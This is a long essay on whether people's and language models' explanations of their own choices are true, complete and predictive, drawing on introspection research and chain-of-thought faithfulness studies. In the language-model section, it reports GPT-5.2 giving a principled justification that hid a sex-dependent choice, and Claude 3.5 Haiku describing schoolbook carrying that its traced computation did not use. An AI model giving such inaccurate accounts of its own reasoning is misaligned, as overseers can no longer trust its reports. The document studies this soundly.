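# Human introspection as evidence about reasoning: why self-explanations can be true yet incomplete

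## What a person's explanation of a choice can get right and leave out

People can usually say why they picked a flat, trusted a stranger or came to a conclusion. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how much these self-explanations reveal of the process behind a choice, and AI researchers now have much the same disagreement about language models that write out their reasoning. They disagree partly because "accurate" can mean several things. A self-explanation can be true and still leave out something without which the person would have chosen differently.

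Introspection is the obvious source of such explanations, but they may also come from memory, general knowledge or guesswork, and the wording may not make clear which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) defines introspection as a way of learning about the mind that must at least concern mental states, belong to one's own mind, and deal with what is happening now or has only just happened. Under this definition, someone who recalls why they chose a flat weeks ago is remembering, not introspecting. Everyday usage is looser, and so is the definition that the cognitive scientist Jérôme Sackur gives in *Introspection* (2026), which is the ability to access one's own mental life, together with what that access yields. Sackur leaves open whether the self-knowledge that social psychologists study is on a continuum with introspection of elementary processes, such as shifts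 of attention.

What an explanation includes also depends on when the person gives it. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, distinguish concurrent reports, which people give by thinking aloud during a task, from retrospective reports, which they give afterward. An experimenter may ask for a retrospective report seconds after the person solves a single problem, or may wait until the end of a long session and ask, "How did you do these tasks?" By then the person remembers little of any one trial, and processes that recur tend to become automatic, which leaves fewer intermediate steps to remember. The person then has to piece together a general answer. In *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000), which tested both methods on decision making, concurrent reports yielded more material and more insight into the steps of the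 decision, though a more detailed report is not necessarily more accurate.

### Sincerity, truth and confabulation

A speaker is sincere if they believe what they say. They can still be wrong, and a liar can say something true by mistake.

Confabulation is a sincere explanation that the speaker has made up without knowing it. In *Stranger than Fiction*, the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti (2017) gives the clinical example of Henry, a man whose brain damage has impaired his memory. Henry says he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. Asked how he has four children, he says they are adopted, which is also wrong. He is sincerely filling the gaps in his memory with whatever seems plausible to him. On Bortolotti's account, healthy people also confabulate whenever they explain a choice with a story that they believe but the relevant evidence does not support. Some definitions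 also require the story to be false. Bortolotti rejects that requirement because a person without the evidence can still be right by accident, though most confabulations are false.

Bortolotti imagines three shoppers who each take the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say it was the brightest. Roberto took it because of its position, not its brightness, so he is confabulating. Sylvia took it because she believed it was the brightest, so her explanation is true even though her belief is false. Swati also took it because of its position, but she hears "Why did you choose it?" as a request to justify the choice, so she names something that would be a good reason for choosing stockings. Nobody could tell the three cases apart from the shoppers' words alone.

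Bortolotti points out that the pair's position may have made it look brightest to Sylvia. If so, her explanation is sincere, true and properly grounded in what she believed, but it leaves out what caused that belief.

### Two flats and three standards

A self-explanation can meet three standards. It can be true. It can be complete, meaning that it names every factor that influenced the choice and how those factors combined. And it can let someone else predict or reconstruct the choice. Even when the choice is simple, an explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another.

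Suppose Ines is choosing between flat A and flat B, and her choice works like a sum. A's shorter commute adds 3 points in its favour, its higher rent subtracts 2.5, and its better light adds 0.5. Ines also happened to see A last, and the fresh impression adds 1 point without her noticing. A wins by 2 points. If the commute added only 1.5 points, A would still win, but by half a point.

| A's advantage over B | Clear win | Narrow win |
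|---|---|---|
| Commute | +3 | +1.5 |
| Price | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Light | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Seen last | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | **+2** | **+0.5** |
| Total without the commute | −1 | −1 |
| Total without "seen last" | +1 | −0.5 |
| Total without the light | +1.5 | 0 |

A difference-maker is a factor without which the outcome would have been different. In the clear win, the commute is the only one: take it away and Ines rents B, but take away the light or the viewing order and she still rents A. In the narrow win, the viewing order is a difference-maker as well. (The light is a borderline case there, since removing it leaves a tie, and the result then depends on how Ines breaks ties.)

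Ines says, "I chose it for the commute," which is true in both columns. In the clear win, the influences in A's favour that she leaves out did not change her choice. In the narrow win, she leaves out one that did, though she gives the same explanation just as sincerely. If she had said "only for the commute", she would have been wrong in both cases, because the light and the viewing order also counted for A.

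The idea of difference-makers comes from a family of philosophical theories on which "c caused e" means, roughly, that e would not have occurred if c had not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* traces the best-known version to David Lewis and reports that two decades of debate have cast doubt on every simple form of it. The simple test can miss factors that mattered. Suppose flat A, in the clear win, also has a garden worth another 3 points, so that it leads by 5. A would still lead by 2 without the commute, or by 2 without the garden, so neither is a difference-maker on its own. Yet B would win without both, so it would be absurd to conclude that neither mattered to Ines. A list of difference-makers can therefore be an incomplete explanation, and "I chose it for the garden" can be true even though Ines would have taken A without one.

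Nobody should expect an explanation to come close to the entire causal story. Lewis's *Causal Explanation* holds that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history, which is enormous. A car crash depends on the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver and the blind corner, and each of these has causes of its own. The "whole explanation" would be the whole truth about all of this, which Lewis thinks nobody is likely ever to know or convey. People who blame the tyre, the drink or the driver's bad upbringing need not disagree about what happened. They are picking out different parts of the same history for different purposes. Even negative information counts, so Ines would explain a little by saying that the balcony had nothing to do with it.

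This is enough to show that what Ines said wasn't false, but it doesn't help a friend predict what she would do next time. Suppose the friend shows her both flats again a month later, side by side, so that neither has the advantage of coming last. Knowing only that she chose A for the commute, the friend predicts she will choose A again. In the clear win she does, by 1 point, but in the narrow win she picks B. The friend also couldn't work out how much more rent she would accept. The penalty for A's price could grow from 2.5 to just under 4.5 points in the clear win before she switched, but only to just under 3 in the narrow one.

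To reconstruct her reasoning, the friend would need even more information: the weights, the options Ines rejected (perhaps a flat C, dropped at once because it had no lift), the steps in order, and the rule she used to turn the weights into a choice. Adding up points is only one such rule. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then fitted models of different choice rules to each person's choices. Only 40% of participants weighed all the attributes and added them up as Ines does. The others used shortcuts, and in the studies of homes around half of the participants relied on a single attribute. If one of them said "I chose it for the commute", that explanation would be nearly complete and would predict their next choice well.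 We can't tell how much the sentence leaves out unless we know how the person chose.

### Explanations from language models

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token joins the input before the model generates the next, as *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) explains. The model can answer a question directly or first write intermediate reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A typical chain of thought uses Pythagoras' theorem to find the missing side, 13 cm, and then adds the sides to get 30 cm. Since this text is already in the input when the model produces its answer, it can help shape the answer.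 *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explainable models for mobile networks, expresses this order as a product of probabilities, p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t): the model draws a reasoning text t given the question x, and then an answer y given both. An explanation that a user requests after the answer cannot have shaped it. A chain of thought comes before the answer but may not have influenced it either. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) deals with cases where the model's answer is settled before the reasoning begins, and the written steps lead up to that answer.

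Researchers call a model's explanation faithful when it matches the process that produced the answer, but they test for different things, and the differences follow the standards above. For Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation must be both true and complete, which means it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. It doesn't have to record every internal computation, so this standard is much less demanding than Lewis's whole explanation, but Ines's sentence would still fail it in the narrow win.

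Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use prediction instead. An observer, itself a language model, sees another model's answer to a question and has to guess its answer to a similar one, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

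If the observer goes from 70% correct to 79%, the explanation has added 9 of a possible 30 points, a score of 0.3. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease and income, scores ran from 0.11 to 0.37, so every model's explanations helped but left most of the observer's errors in place. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar design with human judges alongside the models, and cautions that a gain near zero may only mean that the judges were already guessing well.

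Explanations can also make predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a traffic dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would drive on again.

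An explanation can also predict well but describe the wrong process. Barez and colleagues recount a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal computation found something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, working alongside features that did the addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method gives 95, and it would predict the model's answer to any other sum the model gets right. Barez and colleagues class the account as incomplete because it leaves out the lookup, but it also seems wrong if the model did no carrying at all.

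### Three views of what a self-explanation is

Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, summarizes the view of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people work out the causes of their own responses from an implicit common-sense theory, not by introspection. Ericsson and Simon hold that people can report "heeded information", which is what they are attending to and so hold in short-term memory, but have to infer the rest. On a third view, a self-explanation states what the philosopher Constantine Sandis calls agential reasons, the considerations on which a person acts, which differ from the causes of the choice.

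## The view that people infer the causes of their own choices

People who have just recalled their mother's maiden name can rarely say how they did it, but they can fluently explain why they like a colleague or took a job. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people can't observe the process in either case. People can answer the second kind of question because everyone has theories about why people like their colleagues, while hardly anyone has a theory about how names come to mind. When people explain a choice, they name a cause that seems plausible for that kind of choice, and this feels to them like looking inward.

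For example, a man might say he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, came up with the obvious answer, and then quickly checked that his worst enemies hadn't been there. Some such theories about causes are explicit rules, such as the rule that drivers stop when the light changes. Others come from experience, as when a golfer notices that he is always grouchy after a bad round. When people have neither a rule nor relevant experience, they look for a cause that resembles the effect.

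Self-explanations can still be true on this view. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right whenever the real cause is plausible, easy to notice, and has few plausible rivals. If a stranger hits someone and walks off, for example, the victim will say he dislikes the stranger because of the blow, and he will be right. But anyone who heard about the blow would have given the same explanation. This leads to Nisbett and Wilson's most radical claim, that a correct explanation is no evidence that the speaker observed the process if an outsider could have supplied the same explanation.

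### Causes that people missed

Some of their best cases come from older experiments. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a cluttered laboratory and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found three solutions, such as lengthening a cord with an extension lead, but most couldn't find a fourth. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord, swung it and caught it while holding the other, typically within 45 seconds of this hint. When Maier asked where the idea had come from, they said things like "It just dawned on me." One of them, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Slightly less than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning.

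Maier also tried a decoy, and the results give reason to doubt that that third had noticed the hint at work. He twirled a weight on a cord, which his own tests had shown to be no help. Everyone who saw the decoy before the real hint said that the decoy had helped and that the real hint had played no part. A weight on a string looks more like the solution than a moving cord does, so it seems a more plausible cause.

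Bibb Latané and John Darley studied how people respond to emergencies, such as hearing someone apparently have an epileptic seizure in another room. The more people overheard it, the less likely each was to help. Latané and Darley asked their subjects in every way they could think of whether the presence of others had influenced them, and the subjects persistently said no.

Nisbett and Wilson saw weaknesses in this evidence. Maier used a single spatial problem, which may be hard to put into words, and people have an obvious motive to deny that a crowd kept them from helping. Nisbett and Wilson therefore ran several small studies of more ordinary judgements, in which people knew about the critical stimulus and mostly had little reason to be embarrassed by it.

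In one experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs. The experimenters expected that students who had learned "ocean–moon" would be more likely to say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the frequency of the target answers rose from 10% to 20%. When asked to explain their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third agreed that they had probably had an effect.

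Bortolotti's imaginary shoppers have real counterparts in another of these studies. Interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. In another survey, 378 people judged four different nightgowns and also tended to favour those on the right. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers suggested it, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. The researchers found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They guessed that shoppers look from left to right and hold off deciding, which would make the rightmost pair rather like the flat that Ines saw last.

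One study examined the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences judgements of their particular traits. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or like a rigid autocrat. Most who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students in both groups denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version claimed the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

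People also cited causes that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Cutting a passage about the baby's messy crib did not detectably change how moved readers were, but 86% of those who read the passage said it had added to the impact. In another study, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. They rated the film no lower than students who watched without the noise, but 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

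### Outsiders who make the same mistakes

If people answer from shared theories, someone who wasn't in the experiment should give much the same answers, and Nisbett and Wilson found this to be so. People who only heard a description of Latané and Darley's experiments predicted that the presence of others would make no difference. Readers who hadn't seen Updike's passage about the crib predicted that it would have moved them more. In the word-pair study, outsiders' guesses about which cues would work correlated with the students' own reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. These shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared theory than shared correct answers would be, because two people can both be right when one introspected and the other guessed well. If they keep making the same mistakes, they are probably relying on the same theory.

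Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this more formally. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details independently: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then reported how each detail had influenced each judgement. Observers who saw no file said how such details would influence them. The researchers averaged each group's answers and compared them with each detail's actual effect, which is the average rating with the detail minus the average rating without it. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no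 match.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where there are clear cultural ideas about what should count, and the observers did just as well there, at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. By that standard, the readers showed no privileged access, meaning knowledge of their own mental processes that an observer with the same outside evidence lacks.

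Nisbett and Wilson apply the same standard to experts. When clinical psychologists and stockbrokers say how heavily they rely on various indicators, their answers at least partly match their actual decisions. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to training, in which these experts learned rules for weighing the indicators that they can now recite. They propose checking whether a stockbroker's account of his own weights predicts his decisions any better than his account of his neighbour's weights does. This seems a fair test, but nobody had yet run it.

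### How many of the denials were wrong?

According to Nihm's *Self-reports on mental processes*, psychologists conclude from such experiments that people don't understand the causes of their own behaviour, because participants fail to identify the variable that the experimenter manipulated. The word-pair study shows why this inference can be unreliable. Suppose 40 students learn "ocean–moon" and 40 don't, and 8 of the first group say "Tide" compared with 4 of the second. If the cue put nobody off, it made the difference for 4 of the 8, and the other 4 would have said "Tide" anyway. If one of those 4 says, "My mother uses it, and the word pairs had nothing to do with it," that may be true. Nobody can tell which 4 they are, because the experiment compares groups and doesn't show what any one student would have said without the cue.

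The true share may be more than half. If the pair put some students off "Tide", it must have led more than 4 others to say it. It may also have helped bring "Tide" to mind for someone who would have said it anyway, just as the garden counted for Ines even though she would have taken the flat without one. But this doesn't show that any particular denial was false.

Nisbett and Wilson tried to allow for the people who would have given the answer anyway. For each target word they calculated an "awareness ratio", the number of students who reported an influence divided by the estimated number whom the cue influenced. The ratios ran from 0 to 244%, so for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than the cue was estimated to have influenced. In the example the estimate is 4, so the ratio would be 100% if 4 students credited the cue. That wouldn't prove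 they had any insight, since they might not be the 4 whom the cue influenced. The estimate is also unreliable in groups this small. Chance could easily make it 1 or 7 instead of 4, which would change the ratio to 400% or 57%, so some of the range in the reported ratios may be noise.

The students' omissions are harder to explain away. If the cues made the difference for about half of those who gave target answers, then students who could observe this should have mentioned the cues about half the time, but they almost never did. Many of their explanations therefore left out something that made the difference, though we can't tell which ones. Those explanations may still have been true. "My mother uses Tide" can be part of why "Tide" came to mind, even for a student who wouldn't have thought of it without the word pair. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their stimuli may often have been necessary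 but not sufficient, and that people may often have been right to say that something else mattered more.

The same arithmetic works for the stockings. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani cite figures in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* showing that the pairs, from left to right, attracted 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. For 52 shoppers, that comes to 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If position had made no difference, each pair would have attracted about 13, so on these numbers at least 11 shoppers chose differently because of it. As many as 41 could have truthfully denied that position affected their choice. Some philosophers would defend even the other 11 shoppers' denials, because they think the shoppers were giving reasons, not causes.

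This defence is weaker when the effect is large. Most students liked the warm teacher's accent and most disliked the cold teacher's, so many of their denials must have been wrong. Maier's experiment seems to me the strongest evidence against it, because his subjects had been stuck on the problem for minutes and typically solved it within 45 seconds of the hint. It is hard to believe that many of them were about to solve it anyway.

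Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose most of their situations because they expected people to be wrong about them. They add that this attempt to bias the selection largely failed. Most of the stimuli they expected to matter had no effect, many they expected not to matter had one, and overall their predictions of the effects were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. This fits their theory, since psychologists grow up with the same everyday ideas about causes as everyone else. But it doesn't make the cases representative. We can't use situations that misled both subjects and experimenters to estimate how often people are wrong about why they rented a flat, where the cause may well be something as plausible as the commute.

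### What averages can hide

In 1978 the psychologists Smith and Miller replied that several of these studies used the wrong statistical tests. Nisbett and Bellows, for example, averaged the reports of all their readers. Suppose half the readers find the spilled coffee endearing and like the applicant one point more for it, while the other half find it clumsy and like her one point less. If every reader reports this correctly, the average effect and the average report are both zero. An observer who guesses that coffee makes no difference will match the readers' average, even though each reader knew something that the observer didn't.

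Smith and Miller therefore reanalysed the data, comparing each reader's ratings with her own reports. MacCoun (1983), reviewing the dispute in the thesis *In Search of Introspection*, describes the resulting correlations as small but significant. Readers who called a detail influential tended to give above-average ratings. Smith and Miller consider this clear evidence of access to mental processes. It does show some accuracy that was not visible in the averages, but a reader who knew that she had rated an attractive applicant highly could have inferred that the applicant's attractiveness influenced her.

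Critics also thought it unreasonable to expect people to detect the effect of something when they had met only one version of it, since even the experimenters had to compare groups to detect it. Nisbett and Lee Ross replied in 1980 that people normally meet only one version. Students have a warm instructor or a cold one, never the same man in both versions, so "life itself has a between design". This is a good answer if the question is whether people can observe the causes of their choices directly, because anyone who could wouldn't need the comparison. But experiments that show each person only one version are a poor guide to what people can learn about themselves from many similar choices.

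Later researchers gave people many similar choices, with mixed results. In an experiment by White that MacCoun describes, people rated how much they liked 32 fictitious characters and reported what had influenced them. On three of five traits, those who reported immediately were more accurate than those who reported a week later. When White averaged across people, as Nisbett and Bellows had, the difference vanished. This supports the complaint about averages, though the delay proves less than it seems to, since people may simply have forgotten what they had read about the characters. Wright and Rip had high-school students and their parents rank hypothetical colleges, and people described their own priorities more accurately than their relatives did. Weiss and Brown, on the other hand, had women record their mood every day for two months. The women's beliefs about what affected it were far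 from the statistical estimates and almost identical to the guesses of outsiders. One possible explanation is that people who rank colleges have the relevant facts in front of them, while few people pay attention to what the weather is doing to their mood. (Experimenters took up the comparison with observers again in 2025.)

Smith and Miller also object that the theory can't be falsified, because its defenders count both correct and incorrect reports in its favour. The comparison with observers partly answers this objection, since it would count against the theory if people were reliably more accurate than observers who knew the same outside facts. But *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the comparison confounded. The problem is clear for correct reports, because a person who observed the cause will give the same answer as an observer who guessed it.

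### What the dissonance replication changes

Much of the 1977 review concerns cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when they act against their own views. In a typical experiment, people write an essay that contradicts their opinion. According to the theory, those who feel free to refuse can't blame the experimenter, so they relieve the discomfort by moving their opinion towards the essay. Bem and McConnell found that people whose opinions had shifted this way thought they had held the new opinion all along. Philip Zimbardo, who ran several dissonance experiments, told Nisbett and Wilson that he couldn't remember any subject describing anything like the process he believed had occurred. People who had agreed to eat a grasshopper, for example, said it was no big deal.

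Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the essay experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. In most of the laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees. The experimenters reminded some of them that they could refuse and told others to begin, while a third group wrote about other policies. The reminder made students feel freer to decline but had no detectable effect on their opinions (a difference of −0.03 standard deviations). Both groups that argued for higher fees moved about one point towards supporting them on a nine-point scale, compared with half a point in the group that wrote about other policies.

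Nisbett and Wilson argued that their conclusion holds even if dissonance theory is wrong, because the experiments prove that the manipulation changed people's responses and that people didn't mention it. But if being free to refuse doesn't change people's opinions, then people who deny that it changed theirs are right, and Nisbett and Wilson have counted true reports as errors.

The replication doesn't settle whether this is true in general. Pauer, Linner and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data and found that students who argued against their own views moved toward the essay's position only if they reported feeling free. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that this is only a correlation. Students with strong opinions, for example, may both feel less free to argue against them and be less likely to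 change their minds. They add that they tested one procedure and haven't refuted the whole theory.

Their survey of 104 essay experiments raises a bigger problem for Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review. The earlier studies had a median of 13.5 people per condition, and Bem and McConnell had 48 people in three conditions. The review relies heavily on studies in which people's behaviour changed but their reports of their feelings showed no significant difference. With groups this small, researchers could easily miss a real difference in the reports.

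Other parts of the case don't depend on free choice. Goethals and Reckman had a well-prepared student argue against the views of groups of classmates on busing, the policy of transporting pupils between districts to integrate schools. Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up against it, and on average they remembered having been against it before. The replication doesn't bear on this result, or on the results with the cords and the word pairs.

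### The stocking study in other shops

In 2006, Johansson, Hall and colleagues wrote in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet no research programme was continuing its work. Researchers have, however, studied the position effect further and found that it varies. According to Nakajima and colleagues, one replication of the stocking study had mixed results, and another, with athletic socks, found a preference for the right only when shoppers were in a hurry. In Californian supermarkets, shoppers who faced three rows of the same product took 52% of their items from the middle row. Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, found that people tended to choose the first of two items shown in quick succession, which is the opposite of favouring the pair seen last.

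Nakajima and colleagues did find a preference for the right in Japan, where customers at a university cafeteria took about 129 pairs of chopsticks from the right-hand bin for every 66 from the left. They suspect right-handedness is the cause. In an earlier experiment, a blood-pressure cuff on one arm led people to reach with the other. Those using their right hand took 62% of items from the rightmost row, and those using their left took 63% from the leftmost. The hand people use is a better explanation of which item they take than of which they judge to be the best quality, and the interviewers had asked about the quality of the stockings.

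The argument about self-knowledge requires only that an item's position affects people's choices, in whichever direction, without their knowing it. The cafeteria and supermarket counts support only the claim that position has an effect, because nobody asked the customers to explain their choices. The evidence that shoppers are unaware of the effect still comes largely from the original interviews, and the stocking survey was small.

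### What people do know privately

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know things about themselves that others can't see. People know their own history, their current sensations and what they are attending to, and they know their emotions, evaluations and plans at least better than an observer does. This can make their explanations more accurate. A man may know that he loathes being slapped on the back by strangers, or that he never noticed the supposed cause of his behaviour. But on this view, he lacks access to the process that turns these things into a choice. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He had thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but this didn't explain how he had remembered his uncle's surname.

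Smith and Miller complain that the 1977 article never defines "process", so its defenders can call anything people report correctly "content" and anything they miss "process". This matters for cases like Ines's. Suppose she remembers thinking about the commute just before she decided. If that thought helped produce the decision, she is reporting one of the causes when she reports the thought, whether or not she can observe how it had its effect. Nisbett and Wilson could still say that she is only guessing that it helped. But they allow that she knows what she was attending to, and Ericsson and Simon base their rival account on that kind of knowledge.

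## The view that people report what they attended to

Ines may remember thinking about the commute just before she chose flat A, even if she has no idea how that thought led to her choice. Ericsson and Simon built a theory of verbal reports on memories like this one. In their theory, heeded information (what a person is attending to) stays in short-term memory only briefly, because short-term memory holds perhaps four familiar items and new ones soon replace them. Some items reach long-term memory first, and the person can sometimes retrieve them later. People can report heeded information while it is in short-term memory, or later if they can retrieve it, but they have to infer the rest.

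Ericsson and Simon sort verbal reports into three levels by how much mental work speaking takes. At Level 1, the thought is already in words or numbers, and the person just says it. At Level 2, the thought is in another form, such as an image, and the person has to find words for it. At Level 3, the person has to select from their thoughts or add to them to provide what the listener asked for. For example, drivers who agree to call out every traffic hazard must keep checking whether what they notice counts as one. People who must give a reason for each move in a puzzle have to come up with reasons for moves they made without any.

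"Why did you choose that flat?" is often a Level 3 question. If Ines went through her reasons as she chose, she may be able to repeat them, but otherwise she has to infer them.

### Multiplying out loud

*Theoretical Implications from Protocol Analysis on Testing and Measurement* (Ericsson, 1987) contains a simple example of a Level 1 report. Someone multiplied 36 by 24 in their head while thinking aloud, and the transcript, or protocol, is about twenty short lines long. The table shows most of the transcript beside things the speaker didn't mention.

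| Spoken | Not spoken |
|---|---|
| "36 times 24" | Why they used the schoolbook method |
| "4 times 6 is 24" | How 24 came to mind |
| "4", "carry the 2" | How they kept hold of both digits |
| "4 times 3 is 12", "14" | Adding the carried 2 to 12 |
| "144" | Putting the 14 in front of the 4 |
| "0" | Why the second product ends in zero |
| "2 times 6 is 12", "2", "carry the 1" | That the first 2 stands for 20 |
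| "2 times 3 is 6", "7", "720" | Adding the carried 1 to 6 |
| "864" | Adding the 1 and the 7 to get 8 |

These omissions probably don't all have the same explanation. Adults who know their times tables retrieve 24 in a single step, so they have no intermediate steps to notice, and questioning them further wouldn't help. The speaker had just mentioned the carried 2, so they may have consciously added it to 12 without saying so, or they may have done the sum automatically. As for the zero, they may know that the 2 in 24 stands for 20 but not have thought about it at the time. The protocol doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

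The report is still useful. A listener can tell, for instance, that the speaker didn't multiply 36 by 25 to get 900 and then subtract 36, which also gives 864. Charness (2021), in *Contributions of K. Anders Ericsson to Experimental Cognitive Psychology*, gives a similar example. Someone who squares 35 and begins with "30 x 30 = 900" is probably using a different method from someone who begins with "35 + 5 = 40". A skilled mental calculator might start the second way, since 40 × 30 + 25 also gives the answer, 1,225.

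Nisbett and Wilson could reply that anyone who learned the schoolbook method could have written the protocol for 36 × 24 without hearing the speaker. That is true when the speaker gets everything right, but mistakes are better evidence. Suppose the speaker had said "4 times 6 is 28" and ended up with 868. The slip would account exactly for the wrong answer, and no outsider would have predicted it from the method.

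Ericsson and Simon also point out that if an experimenter asks, "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a person can easily say yes without remembering anything. If the person brings up X unprompted, and X fits the way they solved the problem, the report is much harder to explain unless they remember using it.

### Accurate reports with gaps

On this theory, people should be most accurate when they report particular thoughts as they have them or seconds later. Some of the best evidence comes from a dispute over an experiment by Verplanck and Oskamp, in which people sorted illustrated cards into two piles and said what rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct placements, people placed 71.8% of the cards correctly but stated a suitable rule on only 48.4% of trials, so they seemed to be following a rule they couldn't state.

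Dulany and O'Connell replied that people would place half the cards correctly just by guessing. If people knew the right pile for a proportion k of the cards and guessed the rest, they would place k + (1 − k)/2 of them correctly. Setting this equal to the observed 0.718 gives k = 43.6%, slightly less than the proportion of trials on which people stated a suitable rule. Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials people put the card where they had said they would. This is impressive, though people who have just announced a rule have an obvious reason to stick to it.

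Even an accurate report can be incomplete. Ericsson and Simon give three reasons: the person never attended to the information, attended to it but didn't report it, or has since forgotten it.

Practice creates gaps because people stop attending to steps that have become routine. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run about ten times faster but hides its intermediate results. Dean and Martin had people learn pairs of items, which many did using a linking word. People who practised for ten more trials after learning the list reported fewer links. A beginner may therefore be able to describe a skill more fully than an expert. But Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, say that experts who think aloud still mention the planning, evaluation and reasoning behind their superior performance. Chess masters can say which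 moves they are considering, even though they may not be able to say how they recognize a familiar position.

People also tend to fall silent when a task becomes difficult, so the protocol may contain the least detail about the step researchers most want to know about.

Delay makes reports less complete. Ericsson expects people to remember nearly all the thoughts they attended to if they report them just after a task of about 5 to 30 seconds, but to leave out more after longer tasks. A general question about a whole session is also a problem because people can answer it in several ways. They may remember a method they used throughout, or generalize from the one or two trials they remember. They may also redo a problem and describe what they did this time, or describe how one ought to do it. Interviewers who studied combat pilots avoided this by asking each pilot to recall a particular occasion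 when he had felt disoriented and then describe what he had seen, heard or felt.

Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment that tested whether people's written rules were complete enough to reconstruct their decisions. People learned to sort items into categories and wrote down the rules they were using, in about eight words on average. A week later, they sorted the items again from their written rules, and strangers who hadn't taken part sorted them from the same rules. The writers' new sorts matched the strangers' sorts better than their own original ones. All the sorts agreed closely, so the rules were mostly right, but the writers had probably known something during the original sort that they hadn't written down.

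The psychologist Karl Duncker warned that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". If Ines had thought aloud while choosing and never mentioned that she saw flat A last, we couldn't conclude from this that the order had no effect.

### Why people gave the wrong causes

Ericsson and Simon accept that people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies often guessed, but they blame the questions. In one study, the experimenter told people that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked why they supposed they had. Nobody could answer this from memory alone, because it involves a comparison with strangers. Nor could people who had read a story remember how they would have reacted if a passage had been missing. In most of the studies, the experimenters also waited long enough before asking for the relevant thoughts to leave short-term memory. People could still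 have tried to retrieve them, but guessing was easier, and the experimenters hadn't told them not to guess.

Sometimes people probably had no thought to retrieve. Ericsson notes that when people are asked for a word beginning with "a", many say "apple" and report only that it came to mind. If someone asks why they didn't say another word, they may suggest that they learned "apple" with the alphabet. They may be right, but Ericsson agrees with Nisbett and Wilson that this explanation is no better than a guess about why someone else said "apple".

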